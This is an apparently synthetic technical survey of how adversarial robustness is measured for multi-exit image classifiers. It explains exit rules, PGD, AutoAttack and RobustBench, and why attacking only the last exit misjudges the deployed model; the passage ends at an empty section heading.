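# Testing the adversarial robustness of models whose computation varies with the input

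## How adaptive-computation models work and how robustness is measured

A neural network that classifies images passes each picture through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for each class. In most networks, every picture goes through every layer, so a clear photograph of a horse takes as much arithmetic as one of a horse half hidden behind a fence. An adaptive-computation model uses a rule to choose which parts of the network run for each input, so the amount of computation can vary. Engineers build such models to save time and energy. The rule also makes it harder to measure adversarial robustness, a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when somebody makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs, because standard robustness tests were developed for networks that compute the same function in the same way every time.

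### A network with several exits

Most of the evidence concerns multi-exit networks. These are ordinary networks divided into L consecutive blocks of layers, with a small classifier, called an exit, after each block. For input x, exit i produces a list of probabilities, f_i(x), using only blocks 1 to i and the exit's own layers. *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a multi-exit network as L separate networks that share some of their weights. Each f_i is a complete classifier that a user could deploy, or an attacker could target, on its own.

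Exits can be simple. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, convert existing image classifiers by adding six exits, at the layers closest to 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 percent of the full computation. Each exit has a pooling step that shrinks the data and one fully connected layer. They either freeze the original network and train only the exits, or train everything together on a weighted sum of the losses at all the exits. Joint training usually gives better exits, but the exits can interfere with each other. When Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, added a single early classifier to a ResNet, a common image network, the accuracy of the last classifier fell by up to 7 percent. Their design, MSDNet, avoids most of this loss by connecting later layers directly to the output of all earlier ones,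 and many of the robustness experiments use it.

*BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) gives pseudocode for the loop the network runs at test time. The network runs the first block and its exit, then measures how concentrated the exit's class probabilities are. If the concentration passes a threshold, the network returns the most probable class and stops. Otherwise, it runs the next block and repeats the check. An input that reaches the last exit gets its answer there regardless of how concentrated the probabilities are.

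Two measures of concentration are common. One is the confidence, the largest probability on the list, which has to lie above the threshold. The other is the entropy, −Σ p log p summed over the classes, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equal, and which has to lie below the threshold. (Teerapittayanon and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign, but their stopping rule only makes sense with it.)

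With c_i(x) for the confidence at exit i and τ_i for the threshold there, the exit that answers is

$$e(x) = \text{the first } i < L \text{ with } c_i(x) > \tau_i, \text{ or } L \text{ if there is none,}$$

and the function that users actually meet is

$$F(x) = f_{e(x)}(x).$$

F is the deployed model, which consists of the network, its exit rule and its thresholds. In *When Do Early-Exit Networks Generalize?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) separate the exit policy from the classifiers in nearly the same way. The separation matters because changing a threshold produces a different F without changing any of the network's weights.

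A made-up example shows how much hangs on the rule. A network has three exits and three classes, with a threshold of 0.90 at exit 1 and 0.85 at exit 2. For one photograph of a cat, the exits would give these probabilities if all of them ran:

| Exit | Cat | Dog | Fox | Confidence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
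| 3 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.62 | none |

The confidence at exit 1 is below the threshold, so block 2 runs. The confidence at exit 2 is 0.88, which is above the threshold, so e(x) = 2, the answer is "cat", and block 3 never runs. An entropy rule with a threshold of 0.5 would also stop at exit 2, since the entropies at exits 1 and 2 are about 0.93 and 0.43 (in natural logarithms). If a slight change to the picture lowers the confidence at exit 2 from 0.88 to 0.84, which is below the threshold, the picture goes on to exit 3 and is classified as "dog", even though exit 2 still ranks "cat" far above everything else.

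A model also needs a rule for when no exit passes. Kaya and colleagues apply one threshold to all the exits, including the last, and if none reaches it, they use the answer from the most confident exit. With that threshold at 0.90 in the example, all three blocks run, but the answer is "cat", from exit 2. The rule in *BranchyNet*, with the same thresholds, gives "dog", from exit 3.

The choice of exit matters because the exits often disagree, even on ordinary pictures. Kaya and colleagues tested VGG-16, a standard network with 59 percent accuracy on Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), and found that at least one exit was right for 75 percent of the test images. So for 16 percent of the images, some early exit was right and the last exit was wrong, an effect they call destructive overthinking.

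### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers usually set exit thresholds to meet a computation budget. Huang and colleagues assume that every input reaching an exit stops there with the same probability q, so the share stopping at exit k is proportional to (1 − q)^(k−1) q. They solve for the q at which the expected computation meets the budget, then set the thresholds so that about the right share of a validation set stops at each exit. If three exits require 1, 2 and 3 units of computation and q is one half, then 57, 29 and 14 percent of inputs stop at them in turn, and the average is about 1.6 units, compared with 3 if every input ran to the last exit. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, instead pick the thresholds that save the most computation while accuracy drops by no more than 5 percent, or 15 percent in a looser setting.

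Inputs can be spread very unevenly across the exits. In a *BranchyNet* experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, 65.6 percent of images left a three-exit version of AlexNet at exit 1, 25.2 percent at exit 2 and 9.2 percent at the final exit. Average time on a graphics processor fell from 3.15 to 1.30 milliseconds, and accuracy rose slightly, from 78.38 to 79.19 percent. In a three-exit ResNet, 44.7 percent of images reached the final exit, and accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points. These shares are all for clean images, and the procedures that set the thresholds do not use altered ones, so they do not guarantee where an attacked input will stop.

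### Three ways of answering

A trained multi-exit network can run without a threshold. Xu and colleagues, in the supplement to their paper, classify inference as static, dynamic or random, and the same distinction appears in most of the robustness literature.

In static inference, the answer always comes from the same exit, or from the average of a fixed set of exits, so e(x) is constant and the model behaves like an ordinary network. Researchers often report accuracy at each exit this way to approximate what Huang and colleagues call anytime prediction, where an outside event such as a deadline can force an answer at any moment. Dynamic inference uses the threshold rule. Random inference draws an exit, or a set of exits, from a fixed probability distribution each time an input arrives. Xu and colleagues describe it as their own ad hoc strategy, and use it both as a defence and to approximate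 threshold models whose behaviour under attack is hard to write down.

The exit varies from input to input in both dynamic and random inference. Dynamic inference chooses the exit with a threshold rule, which is deterministic, so anyone with the weights and thresholds can run the model on x and find which exit it will always use for that input. Random inference chooses the exit by chance, so even someone with complete knowledge of the system can know only the probability of each exit.

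Some recent systems fit neither description. *UniExit* (Guan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for small devices that ignores confidence when it picks an exit. It predicts how long the next stage will take from the processor's current state, and continues only if the time used so far, the predicted time and a safety margin together fit within the deadline. The exit then depends on the device's load as well as on x, so the same picture can take different paths on a busy and an idle device.

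Exits are only one way to vary computation. Networks with layer skipping run to the end but leave out some blocks. Hong and colleagues note that this needs an architecture like ResNet, where each block adds a correction to its input, so the input can pass on unchanged when the block is skipped. Spatial sparsity varies computation within an image, running more layers on the region with the animal than on the sky. In expert routing, the basis of mixture-of-experts language models, a small routing function sends each piece of text to a few of many parallel sub-networks. The notation covers all of these if e(x) stands for the set of layers, exits or experts that run for x.

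### Why engineers use them, and what confidence has to mean

Adaptive computation is meant to reduce the computation a model uses, a need that has grown as models have become larger. *UniExit* concerns devices such as cars and augmented-reality headsets, where image recognition and a small language model compete for one limited processor and a late answer may be useless. Guan and colleagues report that their system meets its deadline more than 95 percent of the time when one workload runs alone. Language models often make the exit decision for each token (a word or a fragment of one), so a model can stop after a few layers for an easy word and use more layers for a hard one in the same sentence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, among the recent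 uses of early exits. Guo and colleagues cite speed-ups of two to eight times, but their own comparison of exit policies for MSDNet on CIFAR-10 gives 1.3 to 2.9 times, which seems a safer estimate for image classifiers.

Ideally the model would stop as soon as an exit had the right class, but the right class of a new input is unknown, so the saving depends on a stopping rule that uses confidence instead. Confidence is an imperfect proxy for correctness. For the original VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, Kaya and colleagues found that the network's final classifier had an average confidence of 0.93 on correct answers and 0.71 on wrong ones, but 980 of its 4,135 errors (24 percent) had higher confidence than the average correct answer. An exit that was overconfident in the same way would stop on many of its mistakes.

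The usual remedy is calibration, which means adjusting the probabilities so that about 70 percent of the predictions made with 70 percent confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. Kubaty and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because calibration describes each exit separately, whereas the decision to continue depends on whether later exits would do better. In their example, no exit can classify the input correctly, so well-calibrated exits produce low confidence scores and the input goes through the entire network without being classified correctly.

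Calibration has a more basic limitation under attack because it is an average over inputs drawn from some natural source. Even a perfectly calibrated exit may have many individual inputs on which its confidence is misleading, and an attacker searches for those inputs.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a model fail, usually by giving the wrong class. The usual definition of "slightly" limits the change to each pixel value. Image files store each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 allows each number to move up or down by at most 8, which people rarely notice. The change, or perturbation, δ must satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any value and ε is the limit. Hong and colleagues use ε = 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly less than 8/255. Other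 limits restrict the total change or its Euclidean length, and results under different limits are not comparable.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack within the limit. The quantity of real interest is the share that survives every permitted perturbation:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[F(x_j+\delta)\text{ gives the class } y_j\big],$$

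where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody can compute this minimum by trying everything. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and with a limit of 8 each of them can take up to 17 settings. Testers run an attack instead, a search procedure that looks for a bad δ, and count the inputs on which it comes up empty. The error therefore runs in one direction. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while a failed one may only mean that the search was poor, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one.

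The strength of the search depends partly on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and, in the version Hong and colleagues use, its training data. A black-box attacker can't see the model's internals and can at most send it inputs and look at the outputs. A common black-box method is to build a substitute model, find adversarial examples for it, and try them on the target. This often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer from one model to another.

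For adaptive models, "white-box" needs a more specific definition. Xu and colleagues let their attacker use the gradients of every exit and know how likely the defender is to use each one, but not which exit the defender will use for a given input. That restriction is natural for random inference, but under a plain threshold rule, an attacker with full access could compute which exit will be used.

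### PGD, adversarial training and AutoAttack

The workhorse among white-box attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the loss, a number L(f(x), y) that grows as the classifier f gives less probability to the correct class y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. PGD takes many small steps in that direction:

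$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\big).$$

Here x^t is the altered image after t steps, α is the step size and sign keeps only the direction of each change. The projection Π_ε moves any value beyond the limit back to it, and keeps every value within the valid pixel range. For example, if a pixel starts at 100, with a limit of 8 and a step size of 2, and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, four steps bring the value to 108. A fifth would make it 110, and the projection returns it to 108. PGD-20 and PGD-100 are runs of 20 and 100 steps, while FGSM, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step. The same update can be used with other loss functions for other purposes, as in the slowdown attacks of Hong and colleagues, which make a model compute more.

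The standard defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer runs an attack such as PGD against the current weights and then updates the weights to classify the altered images correctly. This takes a lot of computation because every update includes an attack, and it typically reduces accuracy on clean images somewhat.

Results in the supplement by Xu and colleagues show both the effect of adversarial training and how much measured robustness depends on the attack. They trained ordinary single-exit ResNet-18 networks on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. With standard training, accuracy was 95.46 percent on clean images and 0.78 percent under PGD-20. PGD-based adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 92.17 percent but raised PGD-20 accuracy to 54.20 percent. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, gave almost the same PGD-20 accuracy, 54.09 percent.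 Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, accuracy fell to 25.48 percent for the PGD-trained network and 47.45 percent for the TRADES network.

AutoAttack is the work of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It has four parts:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
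- APGD-DLR is the same search with a loss built from ratios of differences between the classifier's raw scores, so that a network cannot blunt the attack merely by scaling its scores up.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary between two classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining different attacks. One attack may fail almost completely on some classifiers where another works well, and attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. For example, if two attacks each succeed on 40 out of 100 images, with 25 in common, together they succeed on 55.

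All the settings are fixed in advance, for every dataset and model, which removes the temptation to tune an attack badly against one's own defence. That made AutoAttack a convenient common yardstick. By 2022 RobustBench, a public leaderboard, covered more than 120 defence models with it, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard also lists the best known accuracy figure for each model beside the AutoAttack one, an acknowledgement that a fixed recipe can miss things. The alternative is an adaptive attack, one that a tester designs around the particular model or defence at hand. (The word has nothing to do with adaptive computation.)

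PGD and AutoAttack both require the tester to specify a classifier f. Unlike an ordinary network, a multi-exit network has more than one candidate for f, so the tester has to choose. A fixed-path attack, which treats every input as if it ran to the last exit, can give misleading results because inputs may exit earlier. In the three-exit AlexNet, the last exit produces the prediction for only 9.2 percent of clean images.

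## Why an attack on one fixed path can miss failures

An attack on the last exit searches for inputs on which f_L is wrong, but users get their answers from F, the deployed model. The two functions can be wrong on different inputs, so an attack on f_L can make F seem more or less robust than it is.

### Which inputs break the deployed model

Take an image x with correct class y, and let B(x) be the set of all images within the perturbation limit, that is, every x + δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Let R_i be the set of images for which exit i gives the answer, and W_i the set of images that exit i would classify wrongly if it ran. The deployed model is wrong on an image only if some exit answers and that same exit is wrong. An attacker can therefore break the model at x exactly when

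$$B(x)\ \cap\ \big[(R_1\cap W_1)\cup (R_2\cap W_2)\cup\dots\cup(R_L\cap W_L)\big]\ \neq\ \varnothing.$$

PGD on the loss of the last exit looks for a member of a different set, B(x) ∩ W_L. This set leaves out every image on which the model stops at an early exit with a confident wrong answer but the last exit would have been right. It also includes images on which the last exit is wrong but the deployed model is right because it stops at an earlier exit.

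The thresholds determine the sets R_i, so an attacker has to control the confidence at the exits as well as their predictions. To get a wrong answer from exit 3 in a network with more than three exits, the attacker has to keep the confidence at exits 1 and 2 below their thresholds while making exit 3 predict the wrong class with confidence above its own. To get one from the last exit, the attacker has to keep the confidence at every earlier exit below its threshold. The loss at the last exit does not include these confidence conditions, so PGD can keep raising it while the image stays well inside R_1, where the last exit never runs.

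The last-exit test is exact if no image in B(x) can stop early, because F and f_L are then the same function on B(x). Its verdict is also correct if, for every image in B(x), the exit the model uses and the last exit are either both right or both wrong. A last-exit attack cannot confirm either condition, because it ignores the early exits.

An attack on the exit that answers the unaltered image can miss failures because the perturbation can change which exit answers, even when the attacker isn't trying to change it. Haque and Yang (2023), in *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*, attacked ordinary image classifiers and then gave the altered images to early-exit versions of the same networks. With FGSM on CIFAR-10, 25 to 37 percent of the altered images left VGG-16 and MobileNet more than one exit later than the originals had.

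### One picture, two exits

Suppose a network has two exits, two classes (cat and dog), and a threshold of 0.80 at exit 1. The input is a photograph of a cat. Two of the permitted perturbations, a and b, have the effects below. The probabilities are what each exit would give if it ran.

| Version of the picture | Cat at exit 1 | Cat at exit 2 | Exit that answers | Deployed answer | Last exit alone |
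|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 | cat | cat |
| With perturbation a | 0.12 | 0.70 | 1 | dog | cat |
| With perturbation b | 0.85 | 0.40 | 1 | cat | dog |

Under perturbation a, exit 1 gives "dog" a probability of 0.88, which is above the threshold, so the model stops there with a wrong answer. Under perturbation b, the model stops at exit 1 with the right answer, so the user never sees the mistake that exit 2 would have made.

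PGD on the last exit favours b because b raises the cross-entropy loss there more than a does. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of "cat". At the last exit, the loss is 0.22 for the unaltered picture, 0.36 with a and 0.92 with b. At exit 1, it is 0.11 for the unaltered picture, 2.12 with a and 0.16 with b, so an attack on exit 1 would favour a.

Suppose that every permitted perturbation other than a and b leaves both exits right. The deployed model is not robust on this picture, because a fools it. A tester who crafts the attack on the last exit and also scores it there finds b and records a failure. That verdict happens to be correct, but b does not fool the deployed model. If the tester instead runs the deployed model on the picture altered by b, the model answers "cat" and the tester wrongly records the picture as robust.

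Without *b*, the tester who scores on the last exit would wrongly record the picture as robust. The tester who scores the deployed model would find the failure only if the search happened to end at *a*, which is possible because *a* also raises the loss at the last exit. Without *a*, the picture would be safe, but the tester who scores on the last exit would report a failure that no user could encounter.

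### Scoring the last exit or scoring the deployed model

Crafting and scoring adversarial examples on the last exit can be a good way to measure the robustness of f_L, the model with the exit rule switched off. But the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the robust accuracy of F, which uses the exit rule.

Crafting adversarial images against the last exit and scoring the deployed model on them is sounder. Every counted failure is an image that F misclassifies, so the result is a valid upper bound on F's robust accuracy. But the bound may be very loose, because the search does not target errors at the early exits.

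A made-up test set of 100 images shows how much the figures can differ. Suppose the attack makes the last exit wrong on 40 of them. Some permitted perturbation also makes the deployed model wrong on 25 of these, but no permitted perturbation does so on the other 15. On another 15 images, the deployed model can be made wrong only through an early exit. Suppose also that the images crafted against the last exit fool the deployed model in 18 cases.

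| Test | Images it records as broken | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Craft and score on the last exit | 40 | 60% |
| Craft on the last exit, score the deployed model | 18 | 82% |
| Exhaustive search on the deployed model | 40 | 60% |

The last-exit figure equals the true one here only because 15 false alarms cancel 15 missed failures, so the test is wrong on 30 of the 100 images. With different numbers, the last-exit figure could be too high or too low. The 82 percent is a correct upper bound, but it is 22 points above the true figure.

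The choice of which exit to score affects the results even before the attack starts, because an image that the model already misclassifies counts as a failure without any perturbation. Scoring the last exit therefore counts every case of destructive overthinking, where an earlier exit is right but the last one is wrong, as a failure, even if the deployed model would have stopped early with the right answer. Such cases made up 16 percent of the images in the Tiny ImageNet experiment by Kaya and colleagues.

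How loose the upper bound is on real networks depends on how often a perturbation crafted on the last exit also fools the earlier ones. Haque and Yang took white-box attack images that had changed the label at the last exit and looked for the earliest exit where the label had changed. In every combination of network and dataset they tested, the label had already changed at the first exit for more than 77 percent of these images. On such networks, a last-exit attack fools many early exits without targeting them, which is a fair argument that attacking only the last exit is often good enough.

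The argument has limits. A changed label at the first exit doesn't mean that the exit was confident enough to stop the computation. The carry-over was also weaker when the attacker had to work from a substitute model. On CIFAR-10, more than 45 percent of the resulting images failed to fool the first exit of VGG-16. Even when the carry-over is substantial, it doesn't measure how often an attack fools an early exit but not the last one.

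### The Early Attack

Haque and Yang also searched for such images. Their Early Attack tries to change the prediction of every exit except the last, whose prediction it tries to preserve. They consider a system whose attack detector examines only the final output, so a perturbation could corrupt the early exits' predictions without triggering the detector.

Let m be the class that the last exit predicts for the unaltered image, and p_i(j) the probability that exit i gives to class j. The attack combines two loss terms, both of which it minimises:

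$$\ell_1 = -\sum_{j\neq m}\max\big(p_L(m)-p_L(j),\,0\big),\qquad \ell_2=\sum_{i<L}p_i(m).$$

Lowering ℓ_1 widens the lead of class m over every other class at the last exit, which protects the original prediction there. Lowering ℓ_2 takes probability away from m at the early exits. (The sum for ℓ_2 in the paper runs over all the exits, including the last, but the explanation beside it concerns only the others.) The full objective is

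$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| + c\,(\alpha\,\ell_1+\ell_2),$$

where c sets how much the two goals weigh against the size of the perturbation, and α sets how much the last exit weighs against the early ones. Haque and Yang used c = 50 and tried six values of α between 0.001 and 40. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they write the altered image as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and let the optimiser change w, which can take any value. The search starts from a random w and ends at the first success or after a set number of steps.

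An attack counts as a success only if the last exit keeps its label and every other exit gives a different one. These are the success rates in percent, with the best α for each network:

| Dataset | Network | Early Attack | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 86 | 0 | 1 |
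| CIFAR-100 | MobileNet | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 96 | 0 | 2 |

The success rate depends heavily on α. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it is 0 percent at α = 0.1, 35 percent at α = 1 and 10 percent at α = 20.

Haque and Yang attribute the low figures to how closely the exits depend on one another. In MobileNet, only two layers separate the last two exits, and on CIFAR-10 the attack typically changed every exit except those two. In ResNet-56, the exits are further apart, and the attack made them disagree more easily. They conclude that adding exits makes a network more robust to the Early Attack. This is plausible, but their evidence is a comparison of three architectures that differ in many other ways, and no experiment varied the number of exits in one network.

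The attack images did not transfer well to other networks. When images crafted on VGG-16 were tried on MobileNet, both for CIFAR-10, the last exit kept its label in 85 percent of cases, but in those cases the images fooled only 0.73 early exits on average. When images crafted on MobileNet were tried on ResNet-56, both for CIFAR-100, the average was 3.26 early exits, but the last exit kept its label in only 38 percent of cases.

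The zeros for PGD and FGSM come from attacks that Haque and Yang ran to change the early exits' predictions, with a loss that excluded the last exit. A perturbation that fools every exit, including the last, therefore counts as a failed attack. The comparison shows that an attack rarely makes the exits disagree unless it is designed to. It does not show that PGD is harmless to early exits, and the 77 percent figure from the same paper suggests that it is not.

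A more serious limit is that the success rule has no confidence thresholds. The term ℓ_2 lowers the probability of class m without concentrating the lost probability on any one other class. On CIFAR-10, an early exit could end up with 0.05 for m and about 0.11 for each of the other nine classes. The exit then counts as wrong, but its confidence of 0.11 is below any sensible threshold, so the deployed model would continue to the last exit and return the original answer. With 100 classes, a wrong class can come first with even less confidence. This may partly explain the high CIFAR-100 rates, but nobody can tell without the confidences.

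The rule is also stricter than necessary, because an attacker who wants a wrong answer from the deployed model only needs the exit where computation stops to be wrong. The objective penalises the size of δ but does not cap it, so the success rates cannot be converted into robust accuracy at 8/255 or any other perturbation limit. In addition, m is the last exit's prediction, which may not be the correct class.

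The experiment shows that every early exit disagrees with the last one on many images, which an attack on the last exit is not designed to find. Haque and Yang did not test whether the early exits' confidence would also be high enough for the model to use their answers, so a success rate of 97 percent does not mean that an attacker can break the deployed model on 97 percent of images.

### The models AutoAttack and RobustBench suit

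AutoAttack can have the same problems even though it combines four different attacks, because all four target whichever classifier the tester specifies. If that classifier is f_L, they all search the same set, W_L, so using four attacks doesn't help find the failures outside it.

The order of the attacks makes this slightly worse. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. In the cat example, the first attack would find perturbation b, so the other three would never run on that picture, even though the deployed model still gives the right answer.

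Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack, and it worked well on ordinary networks. On 49 deterministic models from published papers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and the difference was more than 10 points in 13 cases. RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard evaluation, and according to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is still the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness.

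The RobustBench leaderboard only accepts models whose gradients with respect to the input are non-zero in general, whose forward pass is fully deterministic, and which run no optimisation loop when they classify. Croce and colleagues set these limits because models without these properties often make standard attacks fail without being much more robust, and because no standard evaluation works reliably on them.

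A multi-exit network with a threshold rule, the most common kind of adaptive-computation model, seems to meet all of these requirements. It is deterministic, its exits are ordinary classifiers with usable gradients, and it runs no optimisation loop. Random inference fails the determinism requirement, and so does a controller like the one in *UniExit*, whose choice of exit depends on how busy the device is. Meeting the requirements does not mean that AutoAttack has been shown to work well on such models. When Croce and colleagues described the benchmark, all its downloadable models were variants of ResNet and WideResNet. Xu and colleagues later found that AutoAttack is not always the strongest attack on multi-exit networks.

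AutoAttack issues a warning when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks achieved. Croce and colleagues added the warning after Square Attack made a difference of more than 10 points on one model. The original paper had reported 52.4 percent robust accuracy for that model, AutoAttack gave 18.50 percent, and Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered it to 7.40 percent.

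This check can reveal misleading gradients, but not that the tester attacked the wrong classifier. If all four attacks target the last exit, they can give the same results and all miss the same failures. Passing the whole deployed model to AutoAttack is better, because Square Attack then uses the outputs that users would get. A path that changes during the search still causes problems for the gradient-based attacks.

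An attack can fail with no sign of trouble except a warning that is easy to miss. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes such a case, in which AutoAttack failed against an ensemble with random behaviour. RobustBench would not have accepted the model, but anyone can still run AutoAttack on it.

### What the guidance on adaptive attacks already asks for

Specialists in robustness testing could object that none of this is new. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for evaluating defences, which Croce and Hein call seminal. Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* ranks actively attacking the defence as by far the most important part of an evaluation. Croce and colleagues also invite adaptive attacks on the models in their leaderboard, particularly where AutoAttack raises a warning. By that standard, an evaluation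 that only runs a stock attack on the last exit of a multi-exit network is incomplete.

The objection is right in principle. Someone designing an attack for the three-exit AlexNet would be unlikely to target only the final exit, since few clean images reach it. Testers are at fault when they treat a benchmark score as a complete evaluation, and Carlini considers weak evaluations a problem across the field rather than in a few careless papers.

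But the advice to design an adaptive attack leaves the design to the tester, and testers often get it wrong. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could end up with poor evaluations, and they blame the lack of a protocol that works without tuning. Croce and colleagues note that the developers of several defences had tried their own adaptive attacks, yet new ones still broke many of those defences. The opposite view, that no fixed protocol can replace an attack designed for the model at hand, is compatible with Croce and Hein's if the protocol is treated only as a minimum test.

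Given the failure set of a multi-exit network, an adaptive attack must search, for every exit that can answer, for images that reach that exit and are misclassified there. An attack that leaves out some of those exits is not fully adaptive, even if it runs for many steps.

### A parallel from ordinary networks

A recent case shows that a standard robustness score can be very inaccurate when the attack ignores the rule that turns a network's outputs into an answer. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that adds dummy classes to ordinary networks, which run every layer for every input. A network for K classes gets 2K outputs, so that every real class has a dummy partner. During training, the developer steers altered images of a cat towards "dummy cat". At test time, the system counts "dummy cat" as "cat", so an image given that label still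 gets the right answer.

With z_j for the score of class j, and y + K for the dummy partner of the correct class y, a standard attack aims for

$$z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i<0,$$

whereas the answer after translation is wrong only if

$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K})-\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}}z_i<0.$$

Suppose an attack produces an image that scores 2 for "cat", 5 for "dummy cat" and 1 for "dog", the highest of the remaining classes. The standard condition gives 2 − 5 = −3, which counts as a successful attack. Once "dummy cat" is translated to "cat", the condition gives 5 − 1 = 4, so the system still answers "cat" and the attack has failed.

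Yu and colleagues built an attack that lowers the scores of the correct class and its dummy partner together, putting more weight on whichever is currently higher. A CIFAR-10 model with a perturbation limit of 8/255 had 58.61 percent robust accuracy after 4,900 steps of AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy was 32.01 percent after 100 steps of the new attack, and 29.52 percent under a 1,000-step version that also tries specific wrong classes. A chart in the same paper shows somewhat different values, 56.80 percent for AutoAttack and 26.42 percent for the longer version, and the paper does not explain the difference. Robust accuracy also fell for two other ways of training the defence, from 57.18 to 31.32 percent and from 50.18 to 39.83 percent.

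Yu and colleagues ran an attack called MIFPE, which rescales the scores in the same way as the new attack to avoid numerical errors but is designed only to move the prediction away from the correct class. With the same number of steps, step sizes and momentum, MIFPE left robust accuracy at 65.14 percent, compared with 32.01 percent under the new attack. This suggests that most of the difference comes from the attacks' objectives and little from better optimisation.

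An exit rule also sits between a network's outputs and its answer, and a last-exit attack ignores it in much the same way. In the cat example, perturbation b corresponds to the dummy class because it meets the attack's own condition for success but leaves the deployed answer unchanged. However, the size of the drop does not carry over to multi-exit networks. The dummy-class defence trains the network to draw attacks into a harmless class, whereas engineers choose exit thresholds to save computation, and ordinary training of a multi-exit network does not steer attacked images towards an exit that gives the right answer.

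## What happens when the attacked exit is not the one that answers

A multi-exit network has a loss at every exit, but PGD maximises a single number, so an attacker has to decide which exits to count. This choice can change measured robust accuracy by tens of percentage points. Most studies of multi-exit robustness have used three attacks that Hu, Chen and colleagues described in *Triple Wins* (2020). They knew of no earlier work on attacks and defences for networks that choose among several outputs.

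### Single, average and max-average attacks

Let ℓ_i(x′) be the cross-entropy loss at exit i on an altered image x′, and B(x) the set of images within the perturbation limit, as before. A single attack raises the loss at one exit:

$$x_i=\arg\max_{x'\in B(x)}\ \ell_i(x').$$

An average attack raises the mean loss over all L exits:

$$x_{\text{avg}}=\arg\max_{x'\in B(x)}\ \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\ell_j(x').$$

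A max-average attack first runs all L single attacks, then keeps the result with the highest mean loss:

$$x_{\max}=x_{i^*},\qquad i^*=\arg\max_i\ \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\ell_j(x_i).$$

The formulas define the goal, and PGD, FGSM or some other method does the search.

Hu and colleagues designed the max-average attack to fool one exit as strongly as possible while still affecting the others. But a high mean loss does not guarantee many wrong exits. With two classes, an exit is wrong when its loss is above ln 2, about 0.69. Suppose the single attacks on a three-exit network give these losses:

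| Attacked exit | Loss at exit 1 | Loss at exit 2 | Loss at exit 3 | Mean | Wrong exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 3 |

The max-average attack keeps the image from the last row, which fools only exit 3, and throws away one that fools every exit. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one very confident mistake can raise the mean loss more than several modest ones. The average attack has the same weakness. With a perfect search, its mean loss would always be at least as high as the max-average attack's, because it can choose any image in B(x), but it could also reach that loss by fooling only one exit.

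### The claims in *Triple Wins*

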